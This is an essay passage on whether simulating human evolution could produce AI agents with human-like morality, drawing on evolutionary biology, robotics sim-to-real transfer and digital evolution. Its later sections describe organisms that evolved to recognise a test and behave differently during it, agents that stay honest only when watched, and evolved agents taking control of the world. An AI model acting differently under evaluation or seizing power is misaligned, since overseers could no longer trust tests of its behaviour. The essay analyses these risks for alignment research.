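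The philosopher Mark Bedau, who studies artificial life, has discussed the hypothesis that simple models can capture the essential features of living systems. He doesn't think this makes living systems easy to predict. On his account of emergence, some large-scale behaviour follows from small-scale rules, but nobody can derive it without simulating it. Even a simple model can therefore lack a shortcut, as rule 30 seems to.

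The robot experiments support Bedau's hypothesis, because a few wheels and artificial neurons were enough to reproduce the conditions under which Hamilton's rule predicts altruism. But the essential features of living systems in general may include little that is peculiar to humans. The hypothesis could hold for kin altruism but not for guilt, which so far appears in simulations only when designers build it in.

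### Which kind of complexity would be a problem?

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with three other properties.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | Finding the exact outcome takes as much computation as running the process | Rule 110 |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start soon become large | Repeated doubling |
| High Kolmogorov complexity | No description is much shorter than the thing itself | A long record of coin tosses |
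| Logical depth | A short description exists, but it takes a long time to run | Probably rule 30's pattern after a billion steps |

A system can be chaotic without being computationally irreducible. Suppose we start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly double it, dropping any whole part each time. After nine steps, 0.1 becomes 0.2 and 0.101 becomes 0.712, so an error of one-thousandth makes the prediction useless. But someone who knows the starting number exactly can skip the intermediate steps by multiplying it by 512 and dropping the whole part. Some chaotic systems can also be simplified. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe one that can settle into either of two broad patterns of movement. A coarse description could predict which one, even though the exact path remained unpredictable.

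The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a random series of coin tosses, that program does little more than list the results. Rule 30's pattern also looks random, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can generate it from eight entries and one black cell. Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long the shortest programs for an object, or programs nearly as short, take to run. The record of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but little logical depth, because printing a list is quick. Rule 30's pattern has great logical depth if there is no shortcut for computing it.

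An irreducible process can also have a very simple result. One pattern in Wolfram's 2024 work alternates between repetition and apparent randomness for 10,863 steps, with no sign that it will end, and then dies out, leaving a blank row.

Kwa's plan in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* needs a short procedure for producing human values. The plan could still work if those values are logically deep, meaning that any short procedure for producing them takes a long time to run. Running the procedure would then be the right way to get them, though it might require too much computation.

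High Kolmogorov complexity would be a more direct obstacle than computational irreducibility. Kwa recognises that if human values have no short description, no short program can produce them, even one that simulates evolution with the 100 most important features. The worry that human values are fragile rules out every short program only if this strong claim is true.

The strong claim is hard to assess, partly because nobody has said how short the description must be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or about 775 megabytes at two bits per letter. A hundred features described in a page each would take about 0.3 megabytes, less than a two-thousandth as much. Most of the genome probably has nothing to do with values, but a genome also needs a body and an upbringing to produce a person who has values. The comparison therefore leaves room for a short description but doesn't show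 that one exists.

Values could also be fragile in a way closer to chaos, if small changes to human evolution would have led to very different values. A simplified rerun would then probably fail, even if human values had a fairly short description. Irreducibility doesn't imply this kind of sensitivity.

A simulation with random mutations could easily produce agents with values as complex as human ones. But the details of those values would come from the simulation's random numbers, while many details of human values may have come from accidents in the real past. Kwa's plan works only if the most important parts of human morality depend very little on those accidents. Whether that is true is a question about biology, and it can't be settled with a theory of computation.

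## Would a second run of evolution produce the same morality?

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably" acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that social animals enjoy each other's company and feel some sympathy for each other, and that these feelings are always present. Hunger may briefly be stronger, but it is hard to recall once it has passed. An animal with a good memory that had taken a companion's food would therefore regret the theft. Once the species could talk, public opinion would reinforce this conscience, as would habit.

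Darwin didn't expect every such animal to have the same conscience as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. These people would still feel torn between impulses and regret giving in to the more fleeting one, so they would meet standard B, a recognisable moral psychology, but not standard C, the particular intuitions humans have. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would want a milder way to limit the hive's numbers. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

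The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson later suggested that a few changes in the ancestral environment could have given humans a radically different morality. Richards (2019) argues in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* that this is impossible because nobody can coherently conceive of a fundamentally different moral system. If he is right, there is a limit to what people could recognise as a morality, but a second run of evolution could still produce creatures with no morality at all.

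Darwin's bees have different duties because they live differently, and a simulation that got human ancestral conditions right would avoid that problem. But evolution also depends on chance. Mutations are random, and an animal with a useful one can die before it breeds. So two runs could start from the same population in the same surroundings and still produce different moralities.

### Gould's tape

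In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and playing it again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, note that Gould described two experiments, one that starts from exactly the same conditions and one that starts with a small difference. A simulation of human evolution would face both problems, since its mutations would differ from the real ones and nobody knows the starting conditions exactly.

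Biologists often explain how identical populations can diverge by picturing a landscape in which each point is a possible genome and the point's height is that genome's fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill. If there is only one peak, every population eventually reaches it, but if there are several, the first few mutations may determine which one a population climbs. Similarly, in the cake-dividing model, the starting mix can determine whether a population ends up fair.

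Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that there are few adaptive peaks and that unrelated species keep reaching the same ones. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, in the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. Some single-celled organisms have evolved a camera-like eye, and another has come to look like a tapeworm. Conway Morris believes that something very like a human was inevitable.

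Conway Morris's examples show that evolution often repeats itself, but not how often it fails to. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, one with a beak and the other with a long finger. Losos thinks researchers should ask why species converge in some cases and not in others. "It's not useful just to keep adding to the two lists," he says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*. Conway Morris's case is also weakest on the point that matters most for morality, since intelligence like ours has evolved on Earth only once.

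### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists have since rerun evolution on a small scale, which Gould thought nobody could do. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth. About every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can revive years later.

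After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 *E. coli* populations had larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness, often because of mutations in the same genes. Only one population evolved the ability to eat the citrate in its broth, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. A mutant with this ability appeared after about 31,000 generations.

Zachary Blount, who works on the experiment, asked whether that population had been lucky or had a history that prepared it for the change. If it was luck, bacteria from any point in its past should be equally unlikely to evolve the ability again, but if history mattered, later samples should evolve it more often. He revived samples from many points and let them evolve, testing more than 40 trillion cells over almost three years, as he recounts in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017). The ability evolved again 17 times,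 always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. According to *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), it never appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion from the first 15,000 generations.

Later work explained much of this. Some of the bacteria had adapted to eating acetate, a waste product of the cells that ate glucose, and the same changes in metabolism happened to make citrate useful to them instead of harmful. A rare mutation then switched on a gene for importing citrate. After that, selection favoured every improvement, so the later steps were predictable.

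Critics question how much this shows. Conway Morris accepts that the accident was genuine but considers it "of only parochial relevance" because most other microbes can use citrate. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the result depended on a special history. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, the bacteria evolved the ability to use it within 12 to 100 generations. The ability also evolved within about two weeks in broth like Lenski's when they moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily. They add that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a gene that helps bacteria benefit from citrate.

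Blount and colleagues consider such intense selection different from the conditions in the flasks. The critics have a good case that citrate use isn't hard to evolve in general. But their results aren't reassuring for someone designing a simulation, because two details that few people would have listed as important in advance, one broken gene in the ancestor and the time between transfers, seem to have made a large difference.

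### When evolution repeats itself

Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations that evolved under the same conditions usually reached similar fitness, but their physical traits differed more, and their mutations differed most. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and gave them a different sugar, maltose. At first some coped much better than others, but within 1,000 generations most of the gap had closed.

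Populations that performed equally well in their own environment often performed very differently in a new one. If the same is true of moral dispositions, two simulated societies could cooperate equally well among their own members but treat strangers quite differently.

The survey concludes that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer the populations have been separated. A newer experiment, reported in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. Ten populations of fission yeast evolved for 10,000 generations under the same conditions as an earlier experiment on budding yeast. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. The fission yeast populations often adapted in similar ways to each other, but mostly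 through different genes from those that had changed in budding yeast.

Evolution may also be more repeatable when a population doesn't have to wait for new mutations. *Beyond fixation* describes populations that researchers moved from one kind of selection to another. Their genomes came to resemble those of populations that had long lived under the new conditions, and replicates followed very similar paths. The paper attributes this to selection acting on the same existing genetic variation each time. Human ancestors also had existing variation, unlike Lenski's bacteria, which all descended from a single cell.

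Blount adds that a change is more likely to recur if it only adjusts something that already exists. On several Caribbean islands, small lizards called anoles have separately evolved short legs for living on twigs and long legs for running on the ground. They already had legs, so selection only had to change their length. A simulation that began with an early human ancestor would have a similar advantage, because the ancestor would presumably already care for its young and keep track of its companions.

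But even a late start leaves time for large differences. Chimpanzees and bonobos had a common ancestor perhaps one to two million years ago, which is no longer than such a simulation would need to run. Chimpanzees sometimes band together to kill members of neighbouring groups, and males dominate females. Nobody has confirmed a raid of that kind among bonobos, and females often outrank males. Differences in habitat and diet may explain some of this, so the comparison isn't a clean replay of evolution. But it suggests that two runs starting from the same ape could differ in how their members treat outsiders and who gives way to whom.

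### Sixty societies and one species

Nobody has replayed the evolution of a moral disposition in a living species, so people who expect morality to recur often point to how much human societies agree about it. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks societies agree because morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. In *Morality as Natural History*, he relates morality to games such as the prisoner's dilemma. His theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

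Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), using ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies from around the world. In 962 cases, an account indicated whether people considered one of these behaviours good or bad, and in 961 of those they considered it good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

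Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals* (2024), using software to count words associated with each of the seven behaviours. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how societies get their food.

This is strong evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that they share the same moral intuitions. Two societies can both value family and property but disagree about which comes first, what counts as fair and how much intentions matter. The researchers were looking for seven particular behaviours, so their results can't show how much of morality lies outside those seven.

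A more basic limit on what the 256 societies can show about a second run of evolution is that they all belong to one species, whose members inherited most of their psychology from the same ancestors. If a biologist took 256 samples from Lenski's unusual flask after the citrate-eaters had taken over, nearly all would contain bacteria that eat citrate. The biologist might conclude that bacteria in this broth always evolve that ability, even though 11 of the 12 populations never did. Human societies could likewise agree because of an accident that happened before they separated.

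### Bats, ravens and voles

Distantly related animals are closer to independent runs of evolution. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, so a complex social habit found in a few species of each probably evolved more than once. Darwin collected reports of such habits, including one of a completely blind pelican so fat that its companions must have fed it for a long time. He also admitted that animals sometimes drive a wounded companion out of the herd or gore it to death.

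Modern studies have better controls. Vampire bats that fail to find blood can starve within a few days, but others in the roost sometimes regurgitate blood for them. For *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) kept 20 bats and withheld food from one at a time on 48 days over two years. The amount of food a bat had previously received from another was 8.5 times as important as their relatedness in predicting how much it gave in return. This looks like reciprocity, which biologists rarely find in other species.

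Consolation appears in several distantly related animals. In *Do ravens show consolation?* (2010), Fraser and Bugnyar found that after intense fights, ravens were more likely to preen or sit with a victim if they already had a close relationship with it. Chimpanzees do something similar. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents* (2016), Burkett and colleagues report that prairie voles groom a familiar companion more after it has had a stressful experience, but closely related meadow voles don't. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and both parents care for the young, while meadow voles usually do neither. A second run of evolution may therefore produce consolation only if it also produces some part of family life.

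These animals provide good evidence that selection can repeatedly produce helping and comforting, but much less evidence about moral judgement. A bat that feeds a former donor may have no view about another bat that refuses to, and a raven may comfort a friend without thinking that anyone wronged the friend.

Guilt is even harder to find in animals. Darwin agreed with the naturalist Louis Agassiz that dogs have "something very like a conscience", partly because they can resist stealing food when their master is away. But in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), Alexandra Horowitz reports that dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten a forbidden treat.

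### Is morality what social intelligence leads to?

Roger Dearnaley thinks the general pattern is predictable. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, he argues that any social animal will evolve instinctive views about how members of its group should treat each other. He says that almost all social animals have some idea of fairness and get upset when others violate it. Because unfair behaviour risks a hostile response, an animal will act unfairly only when it expects to get away with it. He compares the result to a simple social contract. *Alien Axiology* goes further, arguing that behaviour tends to become more social and cooperative as a species becomes more intelligent, on other planets as well as Earth.

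The evidence no longer supports the claim that almost every social species has a sense of fairness. In a famous 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys often refused cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape, which they prefer. Many people took this as a protest against unfairness, but the monkeys may simply have hoped for a grape. Ritov and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined data from 23 such studies on 18 species and found no sign that animals object to getting less than a partner. Animals might still resent unfairness in ways these experiments can't detect.

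Other objections are about how much the argument would prove even if it worked. Dearnaley himself says that a strategy that succeeds for one social species may not suit another in different circumstances. Darwin's example suggests that intelligent bees could have strict rules about how to treat each other and still admire fratricide. *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* criticises a theory on which a species can perceive moral truth only if it evolved with pair bonds and shared child care. If that were so, humans might be the only species in the universe able to perceive it. A defender could reply that any intelligent species would need a long childhood, and therefore help with raising its young. That is reasonable for animals that learn as much as humans do, but it is a guess based on one example.

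Dearnaley's argument is about what animals will come to feel and enforce. He is probably right about the outline of that morality but too confident about its content. Whether an evolved morality is less valid because it arose by accident is a separate question.

### Which dispositions would return?

Standard A, reliable cooperation, is the most likely to reappear in a second run. When partners have repeated chances to help each other, they gain from doing so whatever their brains are like. Kin selection works in bacteria as well as in mammals, and it led the simulated robots to share food in one population after another.

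The chances of meeting standard B depend more on where the run begins. Apes that already form alliances and comfort their friends may need only modest changes to evolve anger on a friend's behalf. Guilt is less certain to evolve. It could return as easily as the anoles' short legs if it grew out of existing fears of losing a partner, but it could be less likely to return, like the ability to eat citrate, if it needed several changes that were at first useless or useful for other reasons. Even a trait that selection rewards can fail to appear, as the ability to compare binary numbers did in more than half of the Avida runs.

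Some of the intuitions in standard C should also reappear. Parents in many species favour their own young, so a simulated human lineage would probably come to believe that a parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger's. Intuitions about rank and outsiders look much more like accidents, since chimpanzees and bonobos differ in how they handle both.

A single run could not show which intuitions were accidents, because it would produce only one set. Suppose the human attitude to outsiders is as rare as citrate use in Lenski's flasks, appearing in one run out of 12. A designer would need 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 6 × 10³³ operations per run, the earlier estimate for the human lineage, 35 runs would take about 2 × 10³⁵ operations.

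## What is lost when the simulated world differs from the real one?

Running a simulation 35 times would reduce the effect of chance, but all 35 runs would share any mistakes in the simulated world. The fidelity gap is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one it represents. Roboticists, who usually call it the reality gap, have studied it since the early 1990s. They evolve a controller, the program that drives a robot, in simulation and then copy it to a real robot. Sim-to-real transfer succeeds if the behaviour still works on the real robot.

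The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the gap between two worlds from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the same controller performs in each. A large difference between the worlds can have no effect on performance. For example, a simulation can get the colour of every wall wrong without affecting how well a robot that finds its way by touch performs.

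### Noise on a real floor

The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in the early 1990s that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, partly because real sensors give fuzzy and sometimes false readings. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They built a simulation from measurements of its sensors and motors, then evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.

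For each task, they did five runs with no random error in the simulated sensors and motors, five with as much error as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice as much. They scored how closely each robot's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour, with 10 as the best score.

| Random error in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
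| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These averages are rough, because the researchers judged the match by eye and scores varied a lot within each group of five. The individual failures are more informative. One controller, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit things on the side where its controller did not use the sensors.

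Too much noise in the simulation caused a different failure. One light-seeking controller drove forward only when random error raised the readings of two sensors at once. The real sensors had less error, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

Forgiveness could depend on noise in the same way, since apologies in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model are useful for repairing mistakes. A simulated society with too few misunderstandings could therefore produce agents that end a friendship over one late favour, and one with too many could produce agents that excuse almost anything.

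### Jakobi's minimal simulations

An obvious response is to make the simulation more accurate in every respect, but that soon becomes slow and expensive. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a cheaper method:

1. Choose the few features of the world that the behaviour needs, and model them reasonably well.
2. Vary everything else at random from one trial to the next, so that no controller can do well consistently by relying on it.
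3. Vary the chosen features slightly too, since the model of them is never exact.

The variation has to be between trials. If every trial has the same heavy noise, agents can evolve to rely on it, as the jittering light-seeker did.

Jakobi first tried this on a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from one side as it drove down a corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulation used two separate corridors instead of a T-shaped maze. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing a wall. A real maze would have had an opening behind the robot at that point, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that direction unreliable, setting them sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes at random. The robots evolved to ignore them. One run took about four hours, while the same testing on a real robot would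 have taken more than 17 months. The resulting controller made the correct turn in all 60 trials in real mazes of three widths.

The second task was to tell a white triangle from a white square under flashing lights. The simulation specified only that a point on a black wall had a brightness between 0 and 13 and a point on a white shape 14 or 15, and it varied how it generated values within those ranges. It did not model the lights. The evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real machine were about 80% reliable under steady lighting and failed completely under the flashing lights.

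Both results depended on knowing in advance what the robot should do. Jakobi warned that if a designer leaves too much out of the simulation, the behaviour may have too little to evolve from. Too much random variation can also stop reliable behaviour from evolving, which is why the first type of neural network Jakobi tried on the shapes failed.

The features that Jakobi models with care have the same role as Kwa's value-relevant features, and choosing them for morality is a separate problem. But randomising the rest has a drawback for morality that it doesn't have for robots, because agents can't evolve to rely on a feature that varies at random. If a designer isn't sure whether long childhoods matter and so varies the length of childhood between trials, the agents will be less likely to evolve the human intuition about what parents owe their children.

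### Where transfer stands now

Robotics now uses domain randomisation, a close relative of Jakobi's method. Designers train a controller in many versions of a simulation with different lighting, textures, weights or friction, hoping that it will handle the real world as one more version. Most of these controllers are trained by adjusting a neural network to improve a score, not by evolution, but they can depend on a simulator's mistakes just as evolved controllers can.

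He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the method to a 2017 experiment in which a program trained only on artificial images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They also describe a four-legged robot for which varying the simulated forces wasn't enough. It walked properly only after researchers improved their model of its motors. Varying the right feature can still make a large difference. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm trained in simulation put a real banana on a plate in 5 of 10 trials, but in only 1 of 10 when its training did not vary the objects' positions.

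Robots trained entirely in simulation can now perform well in the real world. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 demonstrations in simulation and used them to generate 4,800 more. A humanoid robot trained on these completed 66.7% of its attempts at three long real-world tasks. When the same system was trained on real demonstrations, its success rate was 20 percentage points lower. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid trained only in simulation opened many kinds of real door, up to 31.7% faster than people operating the same robot by remote control.

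Simulation is less dependable for predicting how well a robot will do. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five controllers in a detailed simulation of a real robot arm's set-up and then on the arm itself. The simulation ranked all five correctly but overestimated each one's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points.

The gap also varies by material, and He and Xu report that soft objects such as cloth are the hardest. In one 2018 experiment, a robot trained in simulation succeeded at the easiest cloth task about 90% of the time, but at folding cloth diagonally only about 40%. He and Xu graded the evidence for 185 claims about transfer and found no independent replication that met their definition, so all these numbers could differ in another laboratory.

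People may be harder to simulate than cloth. Aljalbout and colleagues write that robot simulators usually represent humans as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a robot could learn to exploit wrong assumptions about them. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid trained with a simulated robot partner to pick up a bottle that the partner had put down. It succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated trials and in 7 of 10 real ones with a human partner. The drop and the sample are both small, but the task required only a simple action from the human.

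### Agents that exploit the simulator

Evolution can also find mistakes the designers didn't know about. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them.

- **Swimmers:** simulated creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, because errors in the physics calculation then gave them free energy.
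- **Soft robots:** the program simulated small bodies in larger steps of time, so robots evolved to be tiny. They sank into the ground between steps, and the program pushed them back out so hard that they vibrated across the floor.
- **Aircraft brakes:** a system for stopping aircraft on a ship evolved to apply enormous force. The number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness.

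The researchers noticed these faults because the behaviour looked absurd or the scores were suspiciously good, but a fault in a simulated society could be much harder to spot. Suppose the program rounds up when two agents split an odd number of units of food. Two agents that share five units get three each, so sharing creates an extra unit. The population would soon share everything, and a designer who hoped for generous agents would be more likely to accept the result than to look for a bug. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "objective gap" for cases in which success in a simulation isn't success in reality, as when a simulator accepts a part that is at the right depth but would come loose in a real fitting.

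A subtler fault would be to simulate a world where nobody can fake a reputation. In Spronck and Berendsen's public reputation system, an agent's reputation followed automatically from what it had done, and agents could not lie, whereas real agents lie when they can. Lehman and colleagues describe robots that used a blue light to signal that they had found food. Once robots had evolved to approach the light, some competitors evolved to switch it on beside poison.

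Agents that evolved in a simulation where reputations were always accurate would never have needed to doubt gossip, so a good liar could turn them against anyone. They might also be less honest than they seemed. If everyone knows about every theft, an agent that would never steal does exactly as well as one that would steal only if nobody could find out. Selection can't favour either type, so chance would decide which became common. The designers would see an honest society in both cases, and would learn which type they had only when the agents could steal in secret.

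Regular timing could cause similar trouble. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, digital organisms had to follow a trail of food whose end they couldn't sense, and in one run they evolved a way to count their steps and stop exactly where the trail ended. If every partnership in a simulated society lasted 20 rounds, agents could likewise learn to cooperate for 19 and cheat in the last. Rosenstock and O'Connor avoid this by ending their matches at random.

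Designers can look for such faults by changing one rule at a time and running the simulation again, though this tests only the rules they think to change. For example, if sharing disappears when the program rounds down, the rounding is probably the cause.

### What is the real floor for a moral disposition?

Roboticists can use inaccurate simulations because they can measure the inaccuracy. Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for transfer ends with testing the robot in the real world, correcting the simulation and training again. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained a controller to balance a pendulum without telling it the pendulum's true weight and length. About ten test runs on the target pendulum closed most of the performance gap. Randomising the weight and length over a wide range during training hardly helped, even though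 the range included the true values. The experiment was an easy case, with only two unknown numbers and a second simulator in place of a real pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when a simulation leaves out something important.

A simulation of human evolution has to deal with two real worlds. One is the ancestral past, and how well the simulation matches it determines whether the agents end up with dispositions like those of humans. Researchers can't measure how often ancestral humans lied about each other, but they can measure the dispositions that resulted, because humans are still here. They could check, for instance, whether guilt follows the same kinds of wrongdoing in the agents as in humans. A poor match would show that something in the simulation was wrong, though not what.

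The other real world is the one where the agents would act after leaving the simulation. Researchers can test many dispositions there at low risk. To find out whether an agent cheats when it thinks nobody is watching, a researcher could give it many chances to steal something of little value.

Care for the helpless is much harder to test. It matters most when an agent has so much power over others that they can't resist or punish it, so a full trial would have to give the agent that power. Designers can pick up a robot that falls over and correct the simulation, but they may be unable to correct anything if an agent with control over everyone turns out to be cruel. In Christiano's thought experiment, people hand the world to an evolved civilisation, and in Kwa's plan, evolved agents take it. Both include tests or selective breeding beforehand, but neither allows a second full trial of how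 the agents use power over humans.

Designers could instead give the agents power over weaker creatures inside a simulation. Each trial would take few resources, so designers could run many. If an agent abused its power in an average of 1 in 100 trials, about 300 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the agent behaves in the trials as it would in reality.

One of Lehman and colleagues' stories shows how that assumption can fail. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying rates began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and to stop copying themselves when they received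 them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes use the abilities that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck.

Selection led these organisms to behave differently in the test without knowing they were being tested, because those that happened to do so survived. The same could happen to agents bred for kindness if the breeding relied on a test. Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the environment where they lived and removing any that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors, but this wouldn't work for agents that no one can remove.

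Another possibility is to give agents a little real power and increase it gradually. This would catch agents that are cruel even to those who can fight back. But others can still punish an agent with limited power, which gives it a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if no one could punish it.

Hickok's result suggests that simulated trials might still correctly identify the kindest of five simulated lineages, even if they made all five look kinder than they were. But Hickok could confirm the ranking only by running all five controllers on the real arm. Hickok also cites a study in which another simulator's rankings agreed only weakly with the real robot's. Someone comparing lineages by how they use unlimited power would have no real-world ranking to check the simulated one against.

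### Humans are out of their environment too

Humans are the best evidence of what happens when evolved moral dispositions operate in a new environment. Evolutionary mismatch occurs when the environment changes so much that a trait no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it. The usual example is the taste for sugar, which helped people find nourishing food when sweet things were rare and now contributes to tooth decay and obesity. The environment has changed just as much for moral dispositions. If the standard description of ancestral life is right, they evolved in groups of around 50 to 100 people and now operate in cities of millions.

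Many moral dispositions still work in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. Most city dwellers pass thousands of strangers without attacking or robbing anyone, and people feel guilty about wronging someone they will never see again. Adoptive parents love unrelated children. Hamilton's rule correctly predicted when the simulated robots would share food, but it doesn't explain this love.

Adoption may be a mistake by the standard of fitness, but hardly anyone thinks that makes it morally worse. Some researchers explain generosity to strangers similarly. They suggest that our ancestors met most people repeatedly, so a habit of treating everyone as a possible future partner rarely did them any harm. Others think that cultures taught people to treat strangers well. Either way, a disposition can stop serving its original function and still be worth having, so designers would have to decide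 whether to judge dispositions by how well they serve that function or by their moral worth.

Other misfires are bad by moral standards as well. People may do a great deal for one suffering child they can see but almost nothing for thousands they can't. Anger that might once have led a neighbour who took too much meat to apologise by evening can now lead thousands of strangers to attack someone online for a single remark.

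Humans have an especially discouraging record with power. When humans lived in groups of 100, even the strongest individual controlled only a few dozen others, who could leave or ally against him. Modern rulers command armies and police forces, and some have killed millions. Others have governed decently and stepped down when their terms ended. People who seek power may differ from those who don't, so history doesn't show what an average person would do as a ruler. But it does show that ordinary human evolution can produce people who should never have that much power. A simulation that reproduced human dispositions perfectly would presumably produce such people too.

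Humans also took thousands of years to move from small groups to modern states, and in that time they could try out laws, courts and limits on rulers, and change the ones that failed. This was slow and often terrible, but it resembled the roboticists' cycle of testing and correction. Agents that went straight from a simulated savannah to the modern world would have no such period unless their designers simulated that part of history too.

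## Which features of ancestral life would a simulation need?

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defines the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of all the conditions that affected how a trait evolved, "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". Each condition counts in proportion to how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness, so the ancestral environment of the eye differs from that of language. The one for guilt might include how often partners let each other down by accident, but probably not the height of the grass. A designer who begins with a grassy plain, some antelope and a band of about 50 people may therefore be starting in the wrong place.

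Tooby and Cosmides' most developed example is incest avoidance. Inbreeding produced less healthy children, partly because it exposed harmful genes and partly because it made families more vulnerable to disease. Relatives usually grew up together, so spending early childhood with someone was a good sign of kinship. Tooby and Cosmides argue that people therefore evolved to lose sexual interest in those they grew up with. Israeli kibbutzim, communes that raised unrelated children together in small groups, showed the same effect, as these children tended to avoid each other as partners when they became adults.

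People tend to feel a sexual aversion to those they grew up with, and this probably contributes to the intuition that incest is wrong. To reproduce the aversion, a simulation would need inbreeding to be harmful and relatives to grow up together, but it wouldn't need to model the savannah. Its agents would also have to be unable to detect kinship directly, or they would have no use for growing up together as a sign of it.

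### What researchers know about ancestral life

A simulation also needs numbers that the definition does not supply. *From computers to cultivation* notes that in practice researchers often treat the ancestral environment as East and Southern Africa in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, object that the Pleistocene was far from stable. Even early modern humans of 150,000 years ago lived very differently from people 40,000 years ago. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes a sharp rise in climate variability between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago, and discusses the hypothesis that such swings favoured flexible behaviour over habits suited to one habitat.

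Tooby and Cosmides had already answered part of this by pointing out that a composite can include variation, just as a description of the weather can include how much the temperature changes. A simulation would therefore have to include the variation too, and a designer who used the average climate throughout might get less flexible agents.

Bolhuis and colleagues also question whether selection stopped mattering when the Pleistocene ended. As many as 10% of human genes may have changed under selection in the last 50,000 years, with farming a major cause. A review of 62 species found that selection of typical strength could shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations. In humans that would take about 700 years of selection in the same direction. It is unclear whether any moral disposition changed this quickly, but a simulation that covered only hunter-gatherers would miss any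 such change.

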